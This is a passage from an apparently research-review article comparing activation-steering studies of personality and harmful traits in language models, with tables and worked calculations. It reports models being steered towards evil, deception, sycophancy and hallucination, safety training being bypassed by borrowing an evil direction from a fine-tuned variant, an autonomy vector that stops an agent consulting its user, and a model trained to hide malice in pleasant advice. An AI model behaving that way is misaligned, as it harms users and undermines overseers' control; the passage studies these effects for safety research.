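Steering with the SAE features also changed the model's results on a test of social skills. Steering towards extraversion improved teamwork and expression but made the model worse at managing details. Steering towards conscientiousness made it better at pursuing goals and meeting responsibilities. Psychologists have reported similar patterns in people, so the features seem to change more than how the model describes itself.

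### Reading a trait without steering

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use a Big Five direction only to measure a model's ordinary personality. Questionnaires are poor at this because small changes in wording can shift the scores. The researchers prompt the model to be high on a trait, low on it, and neutral. They then calculate how far along the line from low to high the neutral activations lie:

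$$c=\frac{(\mathbf{h}_{\text{neutral}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{low}})\cdot(\mathbf{h}_{\text{high}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{low}})}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_{\text{high}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{low}}\rVert^2}$$

A judge scores the high and low answers from 0 to 100, and the model's own score comes from the same position between those two values:

$$s=s_{\text{low}}+c\,(s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}})$$

If the low answers score 10, the high answers score 90 and $c$ is 0.4, the model gets a score of 42.

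This method was the most stable one tested. For extraversion in Qwen2.5-7B, its score had a standard deviation of 2.5 across ten sets of reworded prompts. The standard deviations were 10.5 and 12.8 for two questionnaires, and 15.3 when a judge scored open answers directly.

But a method can be stable without being accurate, as one that always returned 50 would be. The four methods put Qwen's extraversion at 43, 48, 67 and 59. For neuroticism in Llama-3-8B, the activation method gave 32, while the judge gave the model's open answers only 12. This gap may arise because the activation method assumes that the judge's score rises linearly with the projection. If neurotic wording appears only at high projections, a model with a middling projection will sound calm but still get a moderate score from the activation method. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and claim that the method is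 more stable, not that its absolute values are correct.

### Why the reported layers disagree

Two studies of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, show that comparing layers across studies can be misleading. Both used the activation at the last token as the model processed short statements. Cintas and colleagues found that statements for and against a Big Five trait were easiest to tell apart in the last layer. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) found that probes could decode Big Five information well by roughly layer 6, about a fifth of the way through the model.

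The probes had different tasks. Harada and Hamada trained theirs to classify which of the five traits a questionnaire item measures. An item about being talkative and an item about being quiet both count as extraversion, so the topic alone is enough to classify them. Cintas and colleagues separated statements for a trait from statements against it. This requires identifying which end of the scale a statement describes, which plausibly takes more layers.

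Harada and Hamada explain the gap differently, arguing that models recognise a trait in early layers but depend on later layers to express one in an answer. This may be true in general, but it doesn't fit the comparison with Cintas and colleagues, whose models also only read statements.

Their intervention is another case where a probe's reading was easier to change than the model's output. They looked for neurons (single numbers inside an MLP) that respond mainly to one trait, and found most of them in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. They then set the most selective 30% to extreme values. For some traits, this switched the probe's prediction to the intended trait more than 80% of the time, but the model's own choice of label shifted by at most about 50%. Some of the change in the probe's predictions was automatic, because the probe read the same layer that the researchers had altered. The model's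 output was also only the name of a trait, which doesn't show how extraverted the model itself would be.

The studies that located something differ in most of the ways that matter:

| Work | Model | Tokens measured | What the layer was best for | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frising and Balcells | Llama 3.3 70B | Last prompt token | Separating adjectives for high and low levels | Middle to late |
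| Harada and Hamada | Llama 3 8B and six others | Last token of a statement | Recognising which trait an item measures | From about 20% of the depth |
| *The Steerable Self* | Small Llama models | Not given | Judge's score after steering | Early to middle |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Highest value over all tokens | One SAE feature per trait that steers | 6 to 13 of 32 |
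| Bhandari and colleagues | Llama-3-8B and four others | Last token of a text | Changing the next token | Varies with trait and prompt |

The results in the table can't be averaged to find one best layer. Token position alone can change which layer looks best, because the model uses the last token of a prompt to predict the first word of the reply, while the last token of a statement may only summarize what came before. The scoring method also matters, because a layer can be excellent for changing the next token but poor for sustaining a trait over a paragraph, and only a judge who reads the whole answer would notice.

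Zhang and colleagues represented each Big Five trait with one feature from layers 6 to 13, while *Steer Like the LLM* steered evil and sycophancy at layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same depth. This difference doesn't show that the Big Five sit earlier than harmful traits, because Zhang and colleagues picked each feature from many that worked. When they applied the same search to individualism, a cultural value, they could steer it with a feature in layer 8 and with another in layer 22. To compare the depth of evil and extraversion, someone would have to extract both with the same method from the same model, steer the same tokens at every layer, and have the same judge score the answers.

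## Do harmful traits respond to steering differently from ordinary ones?

Harmful traits don't respond to steering in one distinctive way. Some, such as hallucination, are among the easiest traits to amplify, while others barely respond. How far a trait is from the model's ordinary behaviour seems to matter more than whether it is harmful, although safety training probably makes some traits more resistant. Only a few studies have steered harmful and ordinary traits in the same model, and the one that compares them most directly has some serious inconsistencies.

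### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five categories. The categories were personality traits (the Big Five), misalignment behaviours (including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and psychopathy), archetypes (such as pirates and vegan advocates), public figures (such as Marie Curie) and style (such as capital letters).

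They extracted a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at layer 15, using contrasting prompts as in the persona-vector recipe, and added it at the same layer while the model answered. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. For comparison, they used only a prompt telling the model whom to play.

| Category | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting | Difference |
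|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. For example, steering with a Marie Curie direction might change the tone of an answer without adding facts about her life.

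The table contains little evidence that harmful traits score lower because of something specific to steering. Misalignment scored 19.5 points below personality under steering and 18.5 points below it under prompting, so whatever lowers the scores for harmful traits affects both methods about equally.

The high personality score is also hard to interpret without a score for the unsteered model, since an ordinary assistant is already agreeable and conscientious.

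Steering produced much less coherent and relevant answers than prompting did. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, one of which was a GPT-4 model. Steered answers often displayed the trait instead of addressing the user's question. These averages cover all trials, so they may include very strong settings that nobody would use in practice. The paper also doesn't break them down by category, so it's unclear whether steering reduces coherence more for harmful traits than for ordinary ones.

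### Why more steering can produce less of a trait

As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength from 1 to 20, trait scores typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout.

Stronger steering would produce this shape if it made readable answers more extreme but also made fewer answers readable. Suppose unreadable answers score zero for the trait. If 95% of answers are readable at a low strength and those average 60, the overall average is 57. At a moderate strength, 70% readable with an average of 90 gives 63. At a high strength, 20% readable with an average of 95 gives 19. The humour scores that Izawa and colleagues measured in Qwen followed a similar curve.

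How the categories compare depends on the steering strength, which may explain a contradiction in the paper. In the experiment on strength, archetypes and style had the highest peaks, while personality and misalignment peaked lower and declined earlier. But in the main results, personality scored far above archetypes.

Both accounts can be true only if the main results used a poorly chosen steering strength for archetypes. If personality traits averaged 90.8 and archetypes have a higher peak, archetypes should be able to score above 90.8, but they scored 67.1. In that case, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the low archetype score. The finding that public figures did worst is more secure because it appears in both accounts.

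### What fifty behaviours can establish

Fifty behaviours are enough to show that the effect of steering varies widely, and probably enough to detect a gap as large as the one for public figures, but too few to support steering's 1.9-point lead over prompting for misalignment. Bas and Novak report that steering raised hallucination by more than 60 points relative to prompting. If the misalignment category contains ten behaviours and the comparison is with prompted Llama, hallucination alone adds more than 6 points to the average, and prompting would be ahead without it. The psychopathic trait was weaker under steering than under prompting in Llama, so the effect of steering differs even among harmful traits.

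Other details in the paper need correcting. It reports 200 extraction examples per behaviour and 2,000 in total, but 50 behaviours with 200 examples each would make 10,000. The prompted baseline is Llama 3.1 8B in the text but Llama 2 70B in a figure caption. The paper gives no results for the fine-tuning comparison described in its methods section. It tests all 50 behaviours on one model at one layer, so the results can't show that a trait is hard to steer in general.

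### Predicting which traits will steer

Bas and Novak found that the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict how well a direction would steer. Across 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and the average trait score was −0.045. The 95% confidence interval, from about −0.32 to 0.24, leaves room for a modest relationship but not a strong one.

However, it isn't clear which measure of separation the paper correlated, because it defines separation first as the difference between average activations and then as the difference between the trait scores of the two sets of examples. Only the first measure describes the model's internal geometry.

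Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, did find a strong predictor. They tested six models on 38 multiple-choice datasets, including ones for extraversion, agreeableness, narcissism and psychopathy. They measured steerability as how quickly the model's preference for the trait's answer grew with steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

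$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2}{V^{+}+V^{-}}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the difference in means, and $V^{+}$ and $V^{-}$ are the total variances of the activations in the two groups. Suppose the group means are 2 units apart for each of two traits. If each group has a variance of 1 for the first trait, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If each has a variance of 16 for the second, the ratio is 4/32 = 0.125, because the groups overlap much more.

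Across models, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.70 for the trait and attitude datasets and 0.77 for those on recognising safe answers. For the trait and attitude datasets, the squared distance alone had a correlation of −0.03, which seems to explain why Bas and Novak found no relationship. But its rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps between values, was 0.49. The analysis also combined layers, which could hide a relationship within any one layer because distances tend to grow with depth.

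The two studies also measured different outcomes. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice answers. Frising and Balcells found that steering can shift such answers while barely changing free text.

Earlier studies broadly support the importance of clear separation. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examined 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the two groups of examples were well separated along the steering direction and when individual pairs differed in similar ways. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven types of prompt, and all had the intended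 effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual questions.

The number of examples matters too. Bas and Novak found that larger datasets gave smaller differences between the groups but better steering, with the vegan persona as their illustration. Sampling noise can explain this. With $n$ independent examples in each group, the expected squared length of the measured difference is

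$$\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2+\frac{V^{+}+V^{-}}{n}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is now the true difference. If the true squared length is 4 and each variance is 100, ten examples per group give an expected value of 24, most of it noise. With 100 examples per group, the value falls to 6. A long vector may therefore be a sign of too little data.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

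Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared all three methods on the Big Five in Gemma 2 2B. Their prompts included example answers for all five traits. A personality classifier then measured how much each method increased the target trait, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Trait | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering | MMLU change under steering (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
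| Extraversion | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.64 | −14 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.44 | −45 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −25 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 | −3 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 | −43 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.39 | −26 |

Steering had the smallest effect on every trait. Fine-tuning had the largest average effect, but when agreeableness is excluded, prompting averages 0.73 and fine-tuning 0.68. Excluding agreeableness also reverses the order in Llama 3 8B, where the researchers tested only prompting and fine-tuning. The classifier and the fine-tuning data come from the same earlier project, which could favour fine-tuning.

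Steering towards a desirable trait can harm a model's performance on general-knowledge questions. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so steering Gemma towards agreeableness made it do worse than guessing unless its original score was at least 70%. The steered model may often have failed to give a usable answer. On average, prompting and fine-tuning each lowered Gemma's score by only about 7 points. Steering also caused large shifts on a test of social bias, in opposite directions for different traits.

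Openness barely responded to any method. Handa and colleagues attribute this partly to the model being open by default, and partly to overlap between their openness and conscientiousness directions. They filtered the examples and added a direction that contrasts the two traits, but the gain from steering was still only 0.10.

These results are less favourable to steering than those of Bas and Novak, who found it slightly better than prompting for personality. This may be partly because they compared steering with a simple role instruction, which is easier to beat than a prompt with examples. They also reported final scores, which include any level of the trait the model showed before steering, whereas Handa and colleagues measured the change. The smaller model might also be easier to disrupt.

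In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that steering Llama 3 8B nearly matched fine-tuning it on a personality benchmark, scoring 9.60 to fine-tuning's 9.61. The benchmark adds two five-point scores for opposite ends of each trait, so the maximum is 10. Both results are so close to the maximum that it is hard to tell from them which method is stronger.

### Distance from default behaviour

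Zeng and colleagues classified 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b by how strongly the models already showed them and how much steering strengthened them. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait that started lower was steerable if it gained at least 10 points and intractable if it gained less. They also called a trait intractable if they couldn't extract a usable direction for it.

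The most steerable traits were exaggerated or unwelcome behaviors, but not always harmful ones. Hyperbole ranked first in both models. Impoliteness and hallucination were also in the top five for Qwen, while playful creativity ranked above sycophancy in gpt-oss. Steering hardly changed traits that fit an ordinary assistant, such as patience and resourcefulness.

The unsteered score alone predicted the label for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss. Part of this accuracy is automatic, since the unsteered score helps define the labels. The result still supports the idea that many harmful traits seem easy to amplify because assistants seldom show them.

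Success at suppressing harmful traits is harder to judge, because suppression can look easy when a model rarely shows the trait to begin with. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, a 2026 audit of traits including sycophancy and hallucination, found that unmodified models showed them 4% to 34% of the time. Steering lowered this to below 6%, and coherence stayed above 89% in every case except hallucination in Llama, where it fell to 40%.

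Distance from the default can't explain everything. Feng and colleagues extracted a persona vector for each end of the Big Five in Qwen2.5-7B, and these five had very different responses:

| Trait | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

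The careless and self-interested traits both started near zero, but only careless rose sharply. Nervous also rose to almost 97, whereas Sheta reported resistance to neuroticism.

### Safety training

According to Feng and colleagues, self-interest resists steering because of safety training. That is plausible, but they describe the trait mildly, as being competitive, sceptical and direct, and putting personal goals first. Steering with an evil direction would better test whether safety training blocks harmful traits.

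The choice of layer could also explain why self-interest looked resistant. At strength 1, carelessness scored 84.4 when the researchers steered at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. If they had tested only layer 15, carelessness would have looked resistant too. Self-interest stayed below 11 at all five layers they tried, so if a more effective layer exists, it is one they didn't test.

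The effect of safety training is clearer when gpt-oss is steered towards evil. The model refused to write the examples needed to extract an evil direction, so Zeng and colleagues took one from a fine-tuned variant. Steering with it gave an average evil score of 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. That is close to the largest spread possible for this average, so most answers must have been either very evil or hardly evil. In some answers, the model began reasoning towards harmful content and then returned to its safety policy. Safety training had not removed the model's capacity to be steered into evil answers, but it still interrupted some of them.

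None of the 19 general traits tested in Qwen3-8B, including evil, was intractable. Safety training therefore doesn't make every harmful trait resistant to steering, and its effect probably depends on how the developer trained the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide stronger evidence that training matters. They compared the same directions in successive versions of OLMo-3 and found that the evil and sycophantic directions had less effect after preference training.

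### The judge's rubric

Scores for different traits may not be comparable, because Bas and Novak gave the judge separate instructions for each trait. A score of 70 for deception might require more extreme behaviour than a score of 90 for extraversion. This could explain why the gap between personality and misalignment scores is similar under steering and prompting.

They also treated refusals as missing data. If a model refuses half the questions and its other answers average 80 for deception, its score is 80. Counting refusals as zero would make the score 40. This choice matters most for harmful traits, which models are more likely to refuse to show.

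Using several judges only partly solves the problem. Feng and colleagues compared judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose scores for self-interest differed by less than a point at every strength. Three human experts also rated 200 answers, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the main judge's. But the experts and the judge used the same rubric, so their agreement doesn't show that the rubric is equally strict for every trait.

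The human ratings also make the contrast between carelessness and self-interest less certain. Averaged over four steering strengths, careless answers scored 2.22 out of 5 and self-interested ones 2.38. In the main experiment, the averages were about 46 and 11 out of 100. The human check used different questions, so how resistant self-interest seems to steering may depend partly on which were asked.

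## Are traits separate directions or parts of a shared structure?

Trait directions partly overlap, and so do their effects on behaviour. Steering a model towards one Big Five trait usually changes its scores on several others, even after researchers make the directions perpendicular. Much of this shared change is a shift towards more or less socially desirable behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether an evil direction represents malice specifically or general negativity.

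### How overlapping directions interfere

Take two directions of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.4, one for extraversion and one for openness:

$$\mathbf{a}=(1,\;0)\qquad \mathbf{b}=(0.4,\;0.917)$$

A step of length 1 along $\mathbf{a}$ increases the projection onto $\mathbf{b}$ by $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}=0.4$. As measured by the projections, making the model one unit more extraverted also makes it 0.4 units more open.

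Orthogonalising means adjusting the directions until they are perpendicular. The greedy version, Gram–Schmidt, keeps $\mathbf{a}$ and subtracts from $\mathbf{b}$ its component along $\mathbf{a}$:

$$(0.4,\;0.917)-0.4\times(1,\;0)=(0,\;0.917)$$

The new openness direction, rescaled to length one, is (0, 1), and a step along it no longer changes extraversion. But a step along $\mathbf{a}$ still changes the projection onto the original $\mathbf{b}$ by 0.4. The result also depends on which direction the researcher keeps.

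The symmetric version, named after Per-Olov Löwdin, rotates both directions by the same angle, here about 12 degrees:

$$\mathbf{a}'=(0.979,\;-0.204)\qquad \mathbf{b}'=(0.204,\;0.979)$$

Each new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its original, but $\mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{b}$ is still 0.20. If the model's later layers read openness along the original $\mathbf{b}$, the rotation has only halved the spill-over. So perpendicular steering vectors don't guarantee independent traits, even in a perfectly linear model.

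### Spill-over between Big Five traits

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested this in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*. They steered the models with the method described earlier, which picks layers for each trait and prompt, and compared the original directions with five adjusted sets. In Llama, at least one pair of original directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5.

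The models answered interview questions based on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for all five traits from 1 to 5. The table gives the difference between steering up and steering down in Llama, after the symmetric method had removed all overlap between the directions:

| Change in | Openness vector | Conscientiousness vector | Extraversion vector | Agreeableness vector | Neuroticism vector |
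|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.90 | 2.89 | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | −1.11 | 3.00 | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 3.67 | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | 3.25 |

The targeted traits changed by 3.1 points on average and the others by 2.2. The openness vector changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness.

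Orthogonalising the vectors made little difference. Each vector's largest side effect fell, on average, from 3.08 to 2.86 points in Llama and from 2.62 to 2.24 in Ministral. The targeted traits responded about as strongly as before.

Steering one trait also shifts the others. Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness mostly rise together while neuroticism falls, so each vector partly makes the model more or less likeable. Bhandari and colleagues describe this as a shift along a broader social axis and attribute it to correlations in the training text. The main exception is that steering towards conscientiousness made the model less extraverted.

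Some of the spill-over may come from the way the traits were measured. Nearly all the values in a column are multiples of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth, and the denominator matches the number of questionnaire items for the steered trait. The judge therefore seems to have rated all five traits from the same eight to ten answers to questions about the steered trait. An enthusiastic answer about having an active imagination could then score high for extraversion, although nobody had asked the model about other people. Asking separate questions for each trait would be a fairer test.

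The paper also draws a doubtful conclusion about the greedy method. Steering towards conscientiousness with this method lowered it by 3.00 points, and the researchers conclude that the order of the subtractions destroyed the directions' meaning. But they also report that one direction retained −1.00 of its original signal, which looks like an exact reversal, and subtracting overlaps can't reverse a direction. Standard software for this calculation can return a vector with its sign flipped, which would explain the result without any loss of meaning.

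The researchers also report that orthogonalising makes answers less fluent. For openness, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. However, fluency fell for every trait under every method, including a selective method that left at least one direction unchanged. The baseline scores also came from an earlier study, so a difference between the two experiments might explain the drop.

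### Adding trait vectors together

Other researchers describe the traits as more separate. *The Geometry of Persona* (2025) assigns the Big Five traits to specific linear subspaces and manipulates them by vector arithmetic. Feng and colleagues call their persona vectors for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait "approximately orthogonal", though they note exceptions. For example, the nervous and careless vectors overlap, perhaps because texts about anxious people often describe them as distracted.

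Feng and colleagues tested whether trait vectors can be combined by steering with their sums and differences. They rewrote the questionnaire items as everyday scenarios and had a judge rate the model's responses. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. For most single vectors, the score rose almost linearly with steering strength, with correlations above 0.9.

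Effects can add up without being separate, as they do in the toy example. When they add up, a developer can cancel the spill-over. To raise the projection onto $\mathbf{a}$ by 1 and leave the projection onto $\mathbf{b}$ alone, the developer adds $x\mathbf{a}+y\mathbf{b}$ and solves

$$x+0.4y=1,\qquad 0.4x+y=0$$

which gives $x=1.19$ and $y=-0.48$. The same calculation works for five traits if the side effects are predictable, as Feng and colleagues say they are. Bhandari and colleagues' large side effects might therefore be correctable, but someone would have to check that they stay the same when several vectors are active at once.

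Vectors can also interfere across layers. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* steers each trait at a different layer, so steering the first trait changes the activations that every later layer receives. A probe trained on ordinary activations may then point in the wrong direction. The paper's solution, sequential adaptive steering, trains the first probe as usual, then trains the second on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations steered by the first at random strengths. Each later probe is trained the same way. Because the random steering is unrelated to the new trait's labels, the probe learns to ignore it, which makes its direction more nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones.

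The researchers tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. The table gives trait scores from 1 to 5, and perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model:

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Probes trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
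| Sequential adaptive steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

This combination is difficult because, in Bhandari and colleagues' results, steering towards extraversion lowers neuroticism and raises agreeableness, so the three pushes partly counteract one another. Probes trained separately barely changed the traits and nearly tripled the perplexity. Retraining them solved much of the problem, but the results with random layers show that a good choice of layer is also necessary.

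Retraining may have worked better than orthogonalising because it uses the trait labels again. Orthogonalising rotates a direction without checking whether it still separates high from low levels of the trait, whereas retraining can find a different direction that does. But the table covers only the three steered traits, and the model's answers were one-sentence self-descriptions. The result shows that a developer can set several traits together, but it is weaker evidence that the other traits stay unchanged.

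Another way to combine traits is to change the model's weights. *Persona Cartography* (2026) does this with adapters, which are sets of extra weights. For each of five traits, one adapter is meant to raise the trait and another to lower it. Each changed its own trait more than the others, but none affected only that trait. Combining the adapters for low conscientiousness and high extraversion left both traits close to where the separate adapters had put them, but the changes in the other three traits were harder to predict. Training itself also had side effects, since a control adapter trained to leave all five traits alone increased unwarranted apologies almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness.

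### Five agent traits and one decision

A shared structure can also appear when the directions hardly overlap. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered five traits of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B while it carried out tasks with tools: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (willingness to take risks) and deference. In 50 scenarios, the model could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Normally, 78% of its tool calls were requests for help.

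Yap trained a linear probe for each trait on SAE features, then converted the probe's weights back into a direction in the residual stream. The autonomy direction had the clearest effect. Steering with it at a strength of 2 reduced requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and increased other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

The next table shows how each vector affected five simple measures of behaviour. The values are Cohen's $d$, the change in the average divided by the typical spread, so a value of 1 is a large effect:

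| Change in | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Tool use | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| Risk | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Deference | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.52 |

Every vector affected some other trait at least as much as its own. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly move the model along one axis, between deferring to the user and acting alone. He compares this axis with the general factor that some psychologists extract from the correlations among the Big Five.

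The measures exaggerate the similarity. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything and as deferential if it asks at least once, so the first and last rows measure the same behavior in opposite directions. A run in which the model does nothing also counts as autonomous. The persistence and risk vectors have the two highest autonomy scores, but they mostly stopped the model from asking for help without making it do anything else. Therefore, only three of the five vectors provide evidence for a shared tendency to act.

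Steering towards deference also had the opposite of the expected effect, making the model ask for help less often. Yap defines a deferential model as one that follows instructions literally and doesn't challenge the user or make suggestions. Such a model might do the task without asking for help, so how often it asks is a poor measure of deference.

The three vectors that made the model act led to different mixes of actions. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while 88% were web searches with the tool-use vector. This is consistent with the traits sharing one decision about whether to act, while each trait also affects which action the model chooses.

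The vectors were nearly perpendicular, but most came from different layers, and cosine similarity means little across layers. The only two from the same layer, tool use and risk calibration, had a similarity of −0.065. Steering along several unrelated directions could easily produce the same behaviour if the model can only ask or act and strongly favours asking by default. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how easily the model switches from asking to acting.

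Risk is another trait that a probe predicted but steering didn't measurably change. The probes for tool use and risk used the same SAE at the same layer and fitted almost equally well, explaining 79.2% and 79.5% of the variation in their labels. The tool-use vector increased the number of actions the model took on its own, but the risk vector didn't at any strength. Yap infers that the risk direction accompanies bold behaviour without causing it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because counting tool calls would miss a model that took more risks in how it carried out each action.

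Yap also varied when the steering took place. Steering with the autonomy vector throughout had an effect of 1.01 on independent actions. Steering only while the model processed the prompt gave 0.61, and steering only while it generated its response gave 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Whether the model acts independently therefore seems to be determined while it processes the prompt.

This result may not apply to other traits or models. Three of every four layers in this Qwen model carry forward a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier tokens, and Yap suggests the summary already contains the decision. In ordinary transformers, Izawa and colleagues changed evil, humour and other traits by steering only the tokens of the answer. Tone can also change at any word, whereas an agent may commit to a tool call within the first few words.

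### Is evil a trait of its own?

The closest concept to evil in personality research is the Dark Triad of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes the three as sharing a "dark core" of low agreeableness and low honesty-humility. HEXACO adds honesty-humility to the Big Five, and *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) notes that HEXACO is the better model for antisocial behaviour. So even in people, low agreeableness is only part of what makes someone malicious. For example, a blunt sceptic is disagreeable but may not wish anyone harm.

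In *Persona Cartography*, an adapter that lowered agreeableness made Llama-3.1-8B comply with more harmful requests. The paper's definition of agreeableness includes altruism as well as compliance, which may explain why lowering it didn't have the opposite effect. Raising agreeableness made jailbreaks less successful but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Raising conscientiousness as well prevented most of these extra refusals. Low agreeableness therefore makes some harmful behaviour more likely, but complying with a harmful request isn't the same as intending harm.

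The other candidate for the shared structure is general negativity. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped directions for the Big Five, the Dark Triad, evil and sycophancy in ordinary models and in versions with emergent misalignment. The arrangement of the directions hardly changed when the models became misaligned. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning leaves the model's representation of personality in place and changes how the model uses it. Vectors from the original models also worked in the misaligned ones without adjustment.

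Aneja and colleagues describe the evil vector as one of several directions that isolate social valence, meaning how good or bad something is in social terms. Another is the "Semantic Valence Vector", which they constructed. Removing these directions raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying them reduced it below 3%.

In the earlier worked example, ablating the evil direction moved the typical kind answer towards evil, from a projection of −1.7 to zero. If amplifying means multiplying the existing component, doubling −1.7 gives −3.4 and makes the answer even kinder. This would explain why ablation makes a model worse and amplification makes it better, if even the misaligned models usually stay on the benign side of the direction. That may also have happened in Li and colleagues' ablation experiment. On this account, the direction separates good from bad in general, and a well-behaved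 model depends on it as much as a malicious one.

Other evidence suggests that different kinds of misalignment have a common part. The forum post *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment* compares steering vectors for several kinds of misalignment and attributes 60% to 80% of the similarity structure to one shared component, and the rest to components specific to each domain. The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o could be part of such a shared component.

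In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism that doesn't require an evil persona. Models represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. When fine-tuning strengthens one feature, it also strengthens neighbouring features, including harmful ones, in proportion to their similarity. The arithmetic is the same as in the toy example, with training in place of steering. If a harmful feature has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the feature that training rewards, it is strengthened 0.4 times as much.

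A calculation could show how much of the evil direction these ordinary directions account for. Suppose agreeableness and positive valence have a cosine similarity of 0.4, and the evil direction has a similarity of −0.6 with each. The share of its squared length that the two explain together is

$$\frac{0.6^2+0.6^2-2\times0.4\times0.6\times0.6}{1-0.4^2}\approx0.51$$

Adding the two squares would give 0.72, which is too high because it counts the overlap twice. About half of the evil direction's squared length would be left over. If steering with this remainder still made the model cruel, evil would be more than a mixture of low agreeableness and negativity.

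This test should use ordinary assistant answers as the baseline for the evil direction, because compassionate answers would make the direction overlap with agreeableness almost by construction.

The evidence so far favours a mixture, with valence as a large part of it. There is some reason to expect that evil also involves something besides valence, because the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice is harmful while sounding pleasant. That would be hard to explain if evil were only disagreeableness and negativity.

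### Factors native to models

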